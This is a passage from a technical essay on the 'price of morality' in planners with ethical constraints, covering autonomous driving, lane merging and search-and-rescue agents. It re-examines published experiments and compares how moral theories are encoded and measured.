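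On a trip from Home to the Office, the car with a tolerance of 9 uses its allowance on the first of three roads. If traffic there is light, it chooses randomly between driving at the speed limit and driving 10 mph above it. If traffic is heavy, it drives at the limit. It drives cautiously on the other two roads. The penalties depend on pedestrian traffic, not road length, so the planner gains most by neglecting a duty where that saves the most time.

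The largest prices of morality come from detours. Under C ∪ P, the same trip to the Office avoids Sunrise Highway and takes five roads instead of three. On task 2, driving cautiously and avoiding highways and crowded places nearly doubles the travel time.

### A planner that puts ethics first

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, rebuilt the experiment at Caen in France with a different kind of planner. It scores each step of a trip for the harm and the good it does, and then narrows down the car's options in three stages:

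1. In every state, keep only the actions that lead to the least harm.
2. Among those, keep the actions that lead to the most good.
3. Among those, choose the actions that are best for the task.

This ordering is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that even an infinitesimal gain on the first priority then outweighs a large gain on the second. A lexicographic planner therefore has no tolerance to adjust. In the previous section's two-road example, the car would obey the rule on both roads and lose 6.4 minutes, as it did with a budget of zero.

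No task is unrealizable for such a planner either, since some policy always does the least harm. But that policy may be useless. For example, the car would never leave home if every road involved a little harm and waiting there involved none.

The planner gives credit for repairing harm, for example by leaving a forbidden state, but the credit is slightly smaller than the penalty for causing the harm. It therefore prefers a policy that causes one unit of harm to one that causes two and repairs one. It ranks both above a policy that causes two, repairs none and does the most good. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, explain that with full credit the planner could not distinguish a policy that causes harm and repairs it from one that causes none. They rank avoiding harm above doing good so that the agent never does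 harm as a means to a greater good.

The Caen prices for the same three tasks are as follows.

| Constraint | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | H | 25.82% | 26.25% | 34.22% |
| Divine command theory | I | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Divine command theory | H ∪ I | 36.12% | 36.98% | 43.59% |
| Prima facie duties | Duty in light traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prima facie duties | Duty in heavy traffic | 15.47% | 15.98% | 22.46% |
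| Prima facie duties | Both duties | 15.47% | 15.98% | 22.46% |
| Virtue ethics | C | 36.12% | 36.98% | 43.59% |
| Virtue ethics | P | 11.54% | 52.22% | 0% |
| Virtue ethics | C ∪ P | 64.38% | 127.73% | 50.28% |

The price of banning high speed on task 1 is 25.82% here and 14.55% in the 2021 experiment. For the four settings that both teams report under the same names (H, H ∪ I, C and C ∪ P), the Caen prices are between 1.4 and 1.8 times as high. Stojanovski and colleagues say that their prices are meaningful only relative to the model, particularly the way its task reward is constructed. They aimed to show that prices move in the same direction under their method.

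The two papers largely agree on which trip each rule slows down most. In both experiments, H lengthens the trip least on task 1 and most on task 3, while C ∪ P lengthens it most on task 2 and least on task 3. The papers differ on the size of the delay, with a ban on speeding lengthening a trip by a seventh in one and by a quarter in the other.

The two experiments differ in several known ways:

- The 2021 planner maximises task value within a constraint, while the Caen planner minimises harm first and considers the task last.
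- The 2021 definition of the price takes the largest loss over all states. The Caen table gives the loss from the start of the trip.
- The Caen duties have no tolerance, and they allow the car to exceed the limit in light traffic. The 2021 duty of careful operation does not.
- P in the 2021 experiment avoids highways, the School and the College. The Caen version treats any step that reaches a highway or a school as part of a bad trip that the car should avoid.
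- The 2021 paper lists the times for turning, accelerating and waiting. The Caen paper does not specify which of these its task reward includes.

Putting ethics first should not by itself change the price of H. The car can finish every trip without exceeding the limit, so at least one policy causes no harm. Both planners then look for the fastest harmless policy.

The time model could make a large difference. On the invented two-mile trip, leaving out turning and acceleration raises the price of H from 15.6% to 26.5% and the price of H ∪ I from 22.5% to 37.0%. These higher prices are close to the Caen prices for task 2 (26.25% and 36.98%). The Caen reward may also have left out turning and acceleration, but the match doesn't establish this or rule out the other differences.

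### Why prices do not add up

In the Caen experiment, I has a price of zero on its own. As the 2021 paper defines it, I bans only driving at the limit in heavy traffic. Under the task-only optimum, the car always drives 10 mph above the limit, so it already complies. This makes I a strange rule by itself, because a car can obey it by driving faster in heavy traffic. The Caen paper's wording also bans the higher speed, but that rule would force the car to slow down, so its price could not be zero.

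Rule H removes the option of driving faster. With both rules in force, the car must slow to 10 mph below the limit whenever traffic is heavy, and the price of morality on task 1 rises from 25.82% to 36.12%. Rule I therefore adds 10.3 percentage points for a car that already obeys H, but nothing for a car with no other rules.

The Caen duty requires the car to drive below the limit in heavy traffic, which helps explain the joint price. On a fixed route, a car under H ∪ I drives in light traffic as it would under H, which contributes 0.8 of the price of H. In heavy traffic it drives as the duty requires, which adds the full price of the duty. For task 1 the total is 0.8 × 25.82 + 15.47, or 36.13%, compared with 36.12% in the table. For task 2 the same calculation gives 36.98%, which matches the table.

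The calculation gives 49.84% for task 3, well above the actual 43.59%. It assumes that the car keeps to one route, so at least one of the constraints must have made a different route quicker.

Adding the prices of H and the heavy-traffic duty would give 41.29% on task 1, which is too high. Both rules forbid speeding in heavy traffic, so the sum counts that lost time twice.

For the two virtue constraints, the sum is too low on every task.

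| Task | C alone | P alone | Sum | C ∪ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.12% | 11.54% | 47.66% | 64.38% |
| 2 | 36.98% | 52.22% | 89.20% | 127.73% |
| 3 | 43.59% | 0% | 43.59% | 50.28% |

P keeps the car off the highways, where slowing down adds the least time. On the remaining roads, cautious driving adds a larger percentage to a trip that may already be longer. On task 1, C lengthens the task-only trip by 36% and the trip that avoids highways and the school by 47%.

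Task 3 has a different explanation. P alone adds no travel time there, so at least one quickest route already avoids everything P forbids. But C adds less time alone than it does with P, so once C slows the car down, the quickest route must use a highway or pass a school, which P forbids.

An analyst who has measured the price of ten rules separately therefore cannot add up the results to get the price of all ten together. For strict rules like these, the combined price is at least as high as the highest separate price, since a car that obeys all ten rules cannot arrive sooner than a car that obeys only the rule with the highest price. To find the actual combined price, the analyst has to solve the task with all ten rules in force.

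### A definition that does not match its results

The 2021 paper's definition of its virtue constraint conflicts with its prices of morality. Svegliato and colleagues define an action as acceptable in a state if at least one example trip contains that action in that state. If the only example trip takes the highway, the car has to take the highway too. Adding a second example that takes a back road lets the car use either road, which cannot make its best trip slower.

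Under this definition, adding P to C should lower the price or leave it unchanged. However, the price rises on all three tasks, including from 22.35% to 94.43% on task 2. The paper presents this as the expected pattern and says that the price increases with more moral trajectories.

The routes don't fit the definition either, because the car under C ∪ P avoids highways. The cautious trips include driving on any type of road, so a highway should stay acceptable however many trips the designer adds.

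The most likely explanation is that the experiment required the car to satisfy C and P together, with C governing its speed and P its route. The paper does not describe such a rule, so this is an inference from the prices and the routes. The Caen version supports this explanation, because Stojanovski and his co-authors also understood P as a set of things to avoid, and their prices rise in the same way when they add P to C.

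The symbol ∪ may have contributed to the confusion. Joining two sets adds forbidden states in the divine command version, which makes the constraint stricter, but it adds permitted actions in the virtue version as written, which makes the constraint looser. Implementing the written definition would give a price of at most 22.35% for C ∪ P on task 2, less than a quarter of the published figure.

### Errors from encoding a rule in the reward

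Designers can also get a rule wrong when they turn it into numbers by hand. The seven planning and robotics experts in the study described earlier knew MDPs well but had no background in ethics. The researchers measured the violations of each expert's policies over 10 simulated trips. Most of the edited rewards failed to match the permitted average of one violation per trip. Some produced aggressive cars that were faster but averaged more than one violation, while others produced conservative cars that averaged fewer than one and drove more slowly than the rule required.

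These errors would distort any price calculated from the resulting policies, making it too low for an aggressive car and too high for a conservative one. In the example of the car on two roads, the true price with a budget of 1 point is 4.0 minutes. If the designer replaces the budget with a charge of less than 1.0 minute per point, the car breaks the rule everywhere and the apparent price is zero. If the charge is above 2.4 minutes per point, the car never breaks the rule and the apparent price is 6.4 minutes. The travel times alone would not reveal either error, so the analyst also has to check the violations.

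In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) found similar difficulties in a task with no ethical rule. They asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander so that the lander would touch down on a target pad. All could watch pairs of landings, see which one an expert preferred and check which one their own reward scored higher. Six also received a single score for how well their reward agreed with the expert across all the pairs.

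The researchers then trained landers on the finished rewards. For the five practitioners without the score, the landers hit the pad 20% of the time on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one of the five rewards must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. For the six with the score, the average was 63%. The groups were small. Practitioners with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

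## Lane merging when other drivers count

Nashed and colleagues studied constraints that depend on what happens to other people, unlike those on the simulated city car, which limited where and how fast it drove. In their 2021 experiment, two lanes narrow to one, as at roadworks. A car with right of way can either continue, which holds up the other lane, or let a car from that lane merge first.

### The merging model

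Each state of the MDP includes the car's lane, its place in the queue, whether it is moving, and how many cars in each of the two lanes have yet to merge. The car receives −1 for every time step until it reaches the single lane, so the price of morality is measured in time steps, slightly reduced by discounting. The transition probabilities favour one lane over the other and moving lanes over stationary ones. The main experiment has room for two cars in each lane. The car always continues under the task-only optimum.

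To judge an action by its effect on other drivers, the planner needs three kinds of information about them:

- **Values.** The planner needs a value for every state another driver might be in. The researchers assume that the others share the car's goal, so they reuse the car's own model and its task-only values.
- **Correspondence functions.** These give the probability that another driver is in a certain state, given the car's own state. If the car is at the front of the left lane, for example, nobody else can be there.
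- **Impact functions.** These give the probability that the car's move will shift another driver from one state to another. If the car merges, everyone behind it moves up a place.

The planner can then predict each driver's expected value before and after any action. Act utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare it produces, so the first constraint permits only actions that keep the other drivers' total expected value within a tolerance of the best available total. The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would want them to treat you. Its constraint rules out actions that lower any single driver's expected value by more than the tolerance.

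The veil of ignorance comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. Here the designer "veils" part of the state, such as the lane. If two states differ only in the veiled part, the car's value in one must be within the tolerance of another driver's value in the other. This constraint depends only on these values.

It is unclear whether the utilitarian total includes the car's own waiting time. The paper defines the community as all other nearby vehicles, but gives it four members in a model that has room for only four cars in total.

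### What each tolerance permits

The researchers varied the tolerance and recorded what the car did in the states where it had a choice.

| Constraint | No policy | Always allows | Mixture | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | – | – | 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule with accident risk | Below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 and above |
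| Veil over the lane | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 and above |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | Below 1.50 | – | – | 1.50 and above |
| Veil over both | Below 1.78 | – | – | 1.78 and above |

The price is zero wherever the car always continues, and undefined wherever no policy exists. One theory's tolerance limits a total over all drivers, another's limits the loss to a single driver, and the third's limits a gap between two drivers, so comparing the tolerances does not show which theory is stricter.

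The utilitarian constraint always has a solution, because every state has some action with the highest total. However, Nashed and colleagues warn that the price of morality can be unbounded, as it would be for a car that gave way forever. Discounting partly hides this, because with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever adds up to only 100 discounted steps.

The Golden Rule never makes the car give way everywhere, even at a tolerance of zero. This is likely because giving way delays the drivers behind the car, and a large enough loss to one of them rules the action out.

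As the tolerance increases, the result under the veil of ignorance changes directly from no feasible policy to always continuing. This happens because the method uses the car's own task-only values for the other drivers. Suppose the lane is veiled and the right-of-way lane is better than the merging lane by more than the tolerance. The policy must also cover states in which the car is in the merging lane, where it cannot do better than its task-only value, so no policy can close the gap to a driver in the better lane. Once the tolerance covers the gap, the task-only optimum complies and the price is zero. The published ranges are for deterministic policies, but randomizing would not help, because no policy, deterministic or randomized, beats the task-only optimum.

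### Flat stretches in the price curve

As the tolerance rises under the utilitarian constraint, the car's policy sometimes changes while the price stays the same. The price is the largest loss in any state, so it stays the same when a change helps the car only in other states.

Suppose a car will meet one of three merges, each equally likely. Giving way delays the car by 4 steps at merge A and saves the other drivers a total of 6. At B it delays the car by 3 and saves the others 4, and at C it delays the car by 1 and saves them 2. If the utilitarian total includes only the other drivers, the car has to give way wherever their saving exceeds the tolerance.

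| Tolerance | Where the car gives way | Worst-state price | Start-state price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | A, B and C | 4 | 2.67 |
| 2 to below 4 | A and B | 4 | 2.33 |
| 4 to below 6 | A | 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 and above | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |

Merge A keeps the worst-state price at 4 until the tolerance reaches 6. The start-state price falls every time the policy changes, so it reflects an improvement that doesn't appear in the worst-state price.

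Under the utilitarian and Golden Rule constraints, the price can stay level as the tolerance rises, but it cannot go up if the planner finds a policy that is optimal in every state. Both constraints work by removing actions state by state, and a higher tolerance only puts actions back. Let $A_\tau(s)$ be the set of actions permitted in state *s* at tolerance τ. For a higher tolerance τ′,

$$A_\tau(s) \subseteq A_{\tau'}(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

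Any policy permitted at τ is therefore also permitted at τ′. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that an ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every state at once. The task with some actions removed is still such an MDP, so the best policy at τ′ does at least as well in every state as the best policy at τ:

$$V_\tau(s) \le V_{\tau'}(s) \le V^*(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

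Here $V^*$ is the value of the task-only optimum. The loss $V^*(s) - V_{\tau'}(s)$ is then at most $V^*(s) - V_\tau(s)$ in every state, so the largest loss under $\tau'$ is at most the largest loss under $\tau$.

The proof does not cover a planner that optimises only from the start state, since its actions in states it never reaches can be arbitrary. It also does not cover a budget on expected penalties, where the best policy depends on the start state. This is why the worst-state price could rise with the budget in the two-road example.

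### The Golden Rule with accident risk

One version of the experiment adds an extra probability of causing an accident in some states. With this change, the Golden Rule constraint has no solution below a tolerance of 0.50, because in at least one state every action exposes another driver to too much expected harm. At 0.50 and above, the car always continues. The price of morality therefore goes from undefined to zero and is never positive.

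The results without the added risk help explain the jump. In those results, the car may always continue once the tolerance reaches 0.48, so continuing never lowers any driver's expected value by more than 0.48. If the added risk barely changed the safer states, a tolerance high enough to let the car continue in the dangerous state would not restrict it in any other state.

At a tolerance of 0.50, the car behaves exactly as it would with no ethical constraint, and the risk of an accident remains. The price of zero means that the constraint no longer restricts the car, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the car behaves well without giving anything up. A marginal price would not help either, because there is no price just below 0.50 to subtract from.

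If a designer responds to the unrealizable constraint by raising the tolerance until the software returns a policy, the result will be the task-only optimum. The designer could instead use a tolerance of 0.50 in the dangerous states and, say, 0.30 in the others. If the safer states behave as they did in the original version, the car would again give way in some of them and the price would be positive. A separate limit on the probability of an accident would be even clearer, because the current tolerance combines delay and danger in a single number.

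### Poor models of other drivers

The researchers also tested the planner with less information about other drivers. They replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uniform probabilities, which treat every possibility as equally likely.

| What the planner lacks | Act utilitarianism | Golden Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always allows below 1.80, mixture up to 3.80, then always continues | Mixture below 0.48, then always continues |
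| Where the others are | Mixture below 23.43, then always continues | No policy below 60, then always continues |
| How its actions affect them | Always continues | Always continues |
| Both | Always continues | Always continues |

At a tolerance of 0.3, the Golden Rule car with the full models gives way in some states, and the price is positive. Without information about where the other drivers are, it has no policy, so the price is undefined. Without information about its own effects on them, it always continues and the price is zero. The constraint and tolerance are the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the quality of the models.

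The zero price is easiest to explain for act utilitarianism. With uniform impact functions, the planner predicts the same future for other drivers whether the car continues or gives way. Both actions tie for the highest total, so the constraint removes neither. An analyst who looked only at the price would conclude that the car loses nothing by considering other drivers, even though the planner has no information about how the car's actions affect them.

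Uniform probabilities are an extreme case, and real models are more likely to be wrong in one direction. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compared five planners for a car joining a main road from a ramp, with 20 simulated runs each. The planners had no ethical constraint, but all penalised predicted collision risk in the same way.

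A planner that ignored the car's influence on other drivers took 11.5 seconds on average to merge and crashed in 10% of runs. Three others accounted for that influence but overestimated the chance that an approaching driver would yield, and they crashed in 15% to 25% of runs. The paper's planner, which considers several possible reactions to each move, took 8.3 seconds and never crashed.

Two of the overoptimistic planners merged faster than the safe one, in 7.5 and 7.8 seconds. Judging by time alone, safety would seem to add about half a second. But with only 20 runs, a difference of 5 percentage points in the crash rate is a single crash.

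Better models of human drivers are hard to find. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tested two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as stand-ins for human drivers in a simplified merge. Like people, both were more likely to merge first when they were on course to reach the merge point well ahead of the other car. For the same projected lead, people were less likely to go first when they had a larger speed advantage, but neither model reproduced this. A planner that relied on either model could misjudge who would give way.

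### A loss for one car and a gain for the group

The price of morality includes only the planner's own time. Suppose four cars are about to merge, one per time step. Car A has right of way, with B behind it, and C and D are rolling forward in the other lane. If A continues, A and B merge first, while C and D have to stop and then need two extra steps to get going again. If A gives way, it slows down without stopping and lets C and D in.

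| Car | Steps if A continues | Steps if A gives way | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| All four | 14 | 10 | 4 |

If a constraint makes A give way, its price from this state is 2 steps. The group as a whole saves 4.

The saving comes entirely from C and D not having to stop. If they could start again instantly, the total would be 10 steps either way, and giving way would only change who waits. If A and B had to stop as well, and needed three steps to get going, giving way would raise the total from 14 to 16 and the price to A would rise to 5 steps.

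The constraints also disagree about this merge. If A gives way, the other three drivers save 6 steps in total, so a utilitarian constraint that counts only them requires A to give way at any tolerance below 6. If the total includes A's own time, the threshold is 4. The Golden Rule constraint compares each driver's prospects before and after the action. B expects to merge in 2 steps, but if A gives way, B will still need 3 more steps after the first. This is a loss of 1, so the Golden Rule forbids A from giving way at any tolerance below 1. A then continues at a price of zero, and the group misses out on saving 4 steps.

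A group-level measure would put this effect next to the price. One simple version adds up the change in value for everyone, including the planner:

$$\Delta G = \sum_i \left( V_i^{\pi^*_\rho} - V_i^{\pi^*} \right)$$

$V_i$ is the expected total reward of driver *i* when the planner's car follows the policy shown. In the example, ΔG is +4 and A's term is −2. The separate terms are worth reporting because the total does not show that B loses as much time as A without having chosen to give way. The values should come from observed or simulated trips, since a planner with poor models would misestimate the group's gain in the same way as it misestimates its constraint.

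Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measured how autonomous cars affect other road users in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany. For each autonomous car, they ran the same day's traffic again without it and added up the change in everyone else's travel time. This measures the effect of the car being on the road at all, whereas ΔG compares two ways of driving the same car.

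Autonomous cars made up 40% of the traffic. When they all chose routes selfishly, human drivers' trips took 1.66% longer than before the autonomous cars arrived, and total travel time fell by 0.50%. When the autonomous cars also gave a small weight to the delay they caused, human trips took 1.06% longer and total travel time fell by 0.88%, with no average loss to the autonomous cars.

When only the most influential 10% of the autonomous cars were considerate, their own trips became 0.18% longer, while those of the selfish autonomous cars became 4.21% shorter. Total travel time fell by 0.61%, slightly more than when all the autonomous cars were selfish. This fits the pattern of a planner ending up worse off while the group benefits, but the evidence is weak. The difference in total travel time is much smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The considerate cars were also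 chosen for their influence on traffic, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. When the researchers picked the 10% at random, the considerate cars did almost as well as the selfish ones.

Consideration does not always help the group, either. In Ingolstadt, doubling the weight on other people's delay more than cancelled the improvement in total travel time. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that altruistic cars can lower the total cost of travel, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the road network and how congestion builds up on it.

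Measurement is difficult partly because human drivers respond to what the considerate cars do. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of highway where some cars are joining and others leaving. The autonomous cars choose lanes to reduce everyone's total delay, and human drivers then pick whichever lane suits them. As the share of autonomous cars grows, total delay stays flat over wide ranges and falls only at certain thresholds. In a trial with a few considerate cars, their owners could therefore be worse off without anyone benefiting, even on a road where more such cars would reduce the delay.

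## Comparing the price across moral theories

On the second driving task in the previous experiments, the highest price of morality for a virtue constraint was 94.43%, and the lowest for a duty constraint was 7.15%. These figures don't establish that virtue ethics has a higher price than duty. Another virtue constraint had a price of only 22.35%, the same as a constraint based on divine commands, and the duty constraints would have that price too if their tolerance were zero.

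### Four sources of difference

Svegliato and colleagues note that a developer has to choose an ethical theory, a framework that encodes the theory, and the settings of that framework. Each choice can change the price, and so can the task. A difference between two prices can therefore come from:

- The content of the theories, meaning what they count as wrong.
- The form of the constraint. It may ban certain states, set a budget for violations, require the system to imitate examples, or require it to maximise a moral score.
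- The strictness of the constraint, such as its tolerance or the length of its list of bans.
- The task. With a tolerance of 6, the duties cost less than a ban on high speed on driving tasks 1 and 2, but more on task 3.

Content and form are hard to separate because researchers tend to give each theory its own form. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes the usual pairings: utilitarianism becomes a weighted sum, deontology (the ethics of duties and prohibitions) becomes a set of absolute limits, and virtue ethics becomes a built-in tendency towards certain behaviour. These pairings are optional. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) gave ethical constraints both deontological and utilitarian encodings, and the agent tried to comply differently under each.

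The example of the car on two roads shows how to separate a theory's content from its form. Suppose that every broken traffic rule is wrong under a broad theory, but only those broken on road B are wrong under a narrow one. Each theory can take the form of a ban or a budget that allows half as many wrongs as the car would otherwise commit. The prices below are in minutes per trip, for a car that may randomize.

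| Theory | Ban | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: every violation is wrong | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Narrow: only violations on B are wrong | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The broad theory's price is more than twice the narrow theory's, whether both are written as budgets or both as bans. But an analyst who compared a broad budget with a narrow ban would get prices of 2.5 and 2.4 minutes, and might report that the two theories have about the same price.

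Form and strictness overlap in this table because a ban is a budget of zero. With imitation, part of the price can come from having too few examples. A car may have to avoid a safe road, for instance, only because no example trip used it.

*MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents, isolates the effect of the norms' content better than most studies do. It applies the same learning algorithms to four ranked lists of norms. Two of the lists extend the other two by adding a norm about harm to the agent itself. If an agent does worse on a task with the longer list, the extra norm is the likely reason.

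Training can also produce an agent that doesn't follow the theory it is labelled with. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), an agent trained on human feedback to make utilitarian driving decisions chose correctly in only 42.5% of tests. In about half of the scenarios it sacrificed itself instead of minimising casualties, because the human raters liked self-sacrifice. Accuracy peaked at 90.3% when direct supervision replaced the feedback. A price of utilitarianism measured with the first agent would therefore mostly reflect its preference for self-sacrifice.

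### Equal prices with different permissions

Two theories can have the same price but permit different actions. In the driving experiment, the divine-command ban on hazardous and inconsiderate driving (H ∪ I) and the cautious virtue constraint (C) have the same prices because the fastest driving they allow is the same. But in light traffic, the divine-command car may also drive 10 mph below the limit, while the virtuous car must drive at the limit.

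On a fixed route of three roads, the divine-command car therefore has eight permitted speed plans and the virtuous car has one. The divine-command car's other seven plans are all slower than this one, so a planner that minimizes travel time never uses them.

The two constraints could have different prices of morality on another task. If the task rewarded saving fuel, the best plan might be to drive below the speed limit on a highway in light traffic. The virtue constraint would then have the higher price, because it forbids this plan and the divine-command constraint permits it.

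### Comparing whole curves

A fairer comparison varies the strictness of each theory and looks at all the results together:

1. Fix the task, the reward and the start state.
2. Choose a measure of harm that applies to any policy, whichever theory produced it.
3. Solve the task under each theory at many levels of strictness. For a budget, change the tolerance. For a ban, add forbidden states one at a time. For imitation, add or remove example trips.
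4. Record the task value and the harm for every solution, and list the settings that have no solution.
5. Plot task value against harm, with one curve for each theory.
6. Repeat with other tasks and other measures of harm.

The claim that virtue ethics has a higher price than duty is justified for a given task and harm measure if the virtue curve has a lower task value at every level of harm that both theories can reach. If the curves cross, the claim is true only on one side of the crossing. In either case, the claim applies only to these encodings of virtue and duty, and a better encoding of virtue could reverse it.

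Some curves will be a few separate points. Nashed and colleagues found that certain frameworks cannot produce certain policies at any tolerance. In their merging experiment, the utilitarian and Golden Rule constraints shared only one policy, which was to always continue. An analyst may join two points with a line only if the system can choose between the two policies at random and the constraint permits this. A constraint that requires the highest moral score has no tolerance to vary, so it gives a single point.

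### Choosing a measure of harm

Step 2 can determine the result. Suppose breaking the rule endangers one person on road A and four people on road B. One theory limits the number of violations per trip, and another limits the number of people endangered. The car may randomize.

| What the theory limits | Tolerance | Minutes lost | Violations | People endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
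| Violations | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| People endangered | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People endangered | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each theory adds less time than the other when the analyst measures harm in that theory's own terms. At 0.2 violations per trip, limiting violations adds 4.0 minutes and limiting danger adds 5.4. At 0.8 people endangered per trip, limiting violations still adds 4.0 minutes, but limiting danger adds only 2.4.

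This result does not depend on the particular numbers. A limit on some quantity permits every policy that stays within it, so the best permitted policy has the highest task value possible at that level. Another constraint can match that task value at the same level but cannot exceed it. Plotting task value against violations therefore favours the theory that counts violations, whatever decision problem is being solved.

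A measure that belongs to neither theory, such as the expected number of deaths, removes this built-in advantage, but it still requires deciding whose deaths to count. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) compares a German rule with a policy based on a Mercedes-Benz manager's remark. The German rule counts the deaths an action is certain to cause beyond the unavoidable minimum, while the other policy counts only deaths inside the car. If a car can save its one passenger only by killing two pedestrians, killing them scores one under the German rule and zero under the other policy.

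A designer sometimes makes this decision without noticing. Nashed and colleagues point out that a duty to stay in lane protects drivers and passengers but may fail to protect cyclists, construction workers and people unloading vans. An analyst can't avoid such judgements, but can publish the curves for several measures and say which conclusions hold under all of them.

### A search-and-rescue comparison

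In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compared an amoral agent with four kinds of moral agent in a simulated rescue. A vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, and a safe haven in one corner. The user assigns one victim to the vehicle, which has to reach that person within 45 time units and then drive to the haven. It can carry two people. Entering a hazardous cell breaks a norm.

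Each agent ran the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, a move into a hazardous cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took one unit like any other move, and these are the results:

| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Completes the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
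| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

When hazards slowed the vehicle down, the amoral agent completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues and the deontic agent completed 81.3%. The price of morality in this condition is unknown because the amoral agent was not the task-only optimum. It drove straight through hazards even when going around them would have been faster. Using it as the baseline would give a negative price, which the definition rules out because no policy can beat the task-only optimum.

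The condition without the delay is more useful, because nothing can beat a success rate of 100%. The deontic agent's loss of 18.9 percentage points is therefore an upper limit on the price of avoiding hazards. The actual price may be lower, because this agent replaces one move at a time without planning a new route, and a better planner might save more people.

The grid's layout suggests the limit is close to the true price. The five hazard zones cover roughly 18% to 20% of cells, depending on how much they overlap. If victims start in random cells, about the same share of assigned victims will be inside a hazard zone, where no agent can reach them without breaking the norm. That would account for nearly all of the deontic agent's failures.

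The utilitarian agent's loss reflects its encoding more than utilitarianism itself. Its score gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and hazards. But when the agent considers an extra rescue, it compares its current score only with the score just after the pickup. It therefore counts the 50 points for picking up a nearby victim but ignores the 100 it will lose if the detour causes the assigned victim to die later. A utilitarian agent that planned the whole mission would count that death.

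The dutiful agent makes an extra rescue only if it can still save the assigned victim. It rescued an average of 1.540 people per mission, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The amoral agent never rescues more than one. The dutiful agent's price of morality is 18.9 points when the task is to save the assigned victim. But if the task is to save as many people as possible, it does better than the amoral agent, which is then no longer a suitable baseline.

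### Planning under several theories

So far each planner has followed a single set of moral rules. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents one for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In its example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla.

In the simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. He has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits, so he survives the wait with probability 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that he and Carla both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. A utilitarian would have Hal steal, while an absolute ban on stealing would require him to wait. A planner that had to satisfy both theories would find no policy,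 so there would be no price to measure.

Kolker and colleagues look back at the decision from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some theory, another policy could have turned out better and was also the better choice in advance. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability of reaching such an outcome. For stealing it is 1.0, because every outcome involves a theft that Hal could have avoided. For waiting it is 0.84, the probability that Hal dies. The planner chooses waiting because its non-acceptability is lower.

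The price is still measured from the task-only optimum, but now to the least unacceptable policy instead of one that satisfies every theory. A least unacceptable policy always exists, so the price is always defined, even when that policy violates one of the theories. A report of the price therefore needs to include the policy's non-acceptability.

A longer version of the example shows why. Hal now faces a choice every ten minutes for 200 minutes and can leave money for Carla. When the planner ranks Hal's and Carla's welfare equally, Hal steals, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises this to 0.237, but Hal still steals and the expected outcomes for both people stay the same. A price based only on Hal's actions would be the same in both cases.

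The researchers also tried a version with a budget, which they describe as the cost an agent is willing to "spend on morality". The goal is for Hal to get insulin, and each ten-minute step has a cost of 1. With a budget of 18.5 and Carla's welfare as the only moral theory, the planner chose a policy with an expected cost of 18.387 and an expected utility of −0.77 for Carla. Without a budget, putting Carla first keeps Hal at home, and she loses no utility. With a budget, the designer decides in advance how much task value to give up and measures the moral loss instead.

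### Whether the price is a real loss

A utilitarian may object that task value is already part of morality. If the van is delivering medicine, the five minutes it loses matter for the same reason the children's safety does. The right policy is then the one with the highest total value, and the price is only one part of that total.

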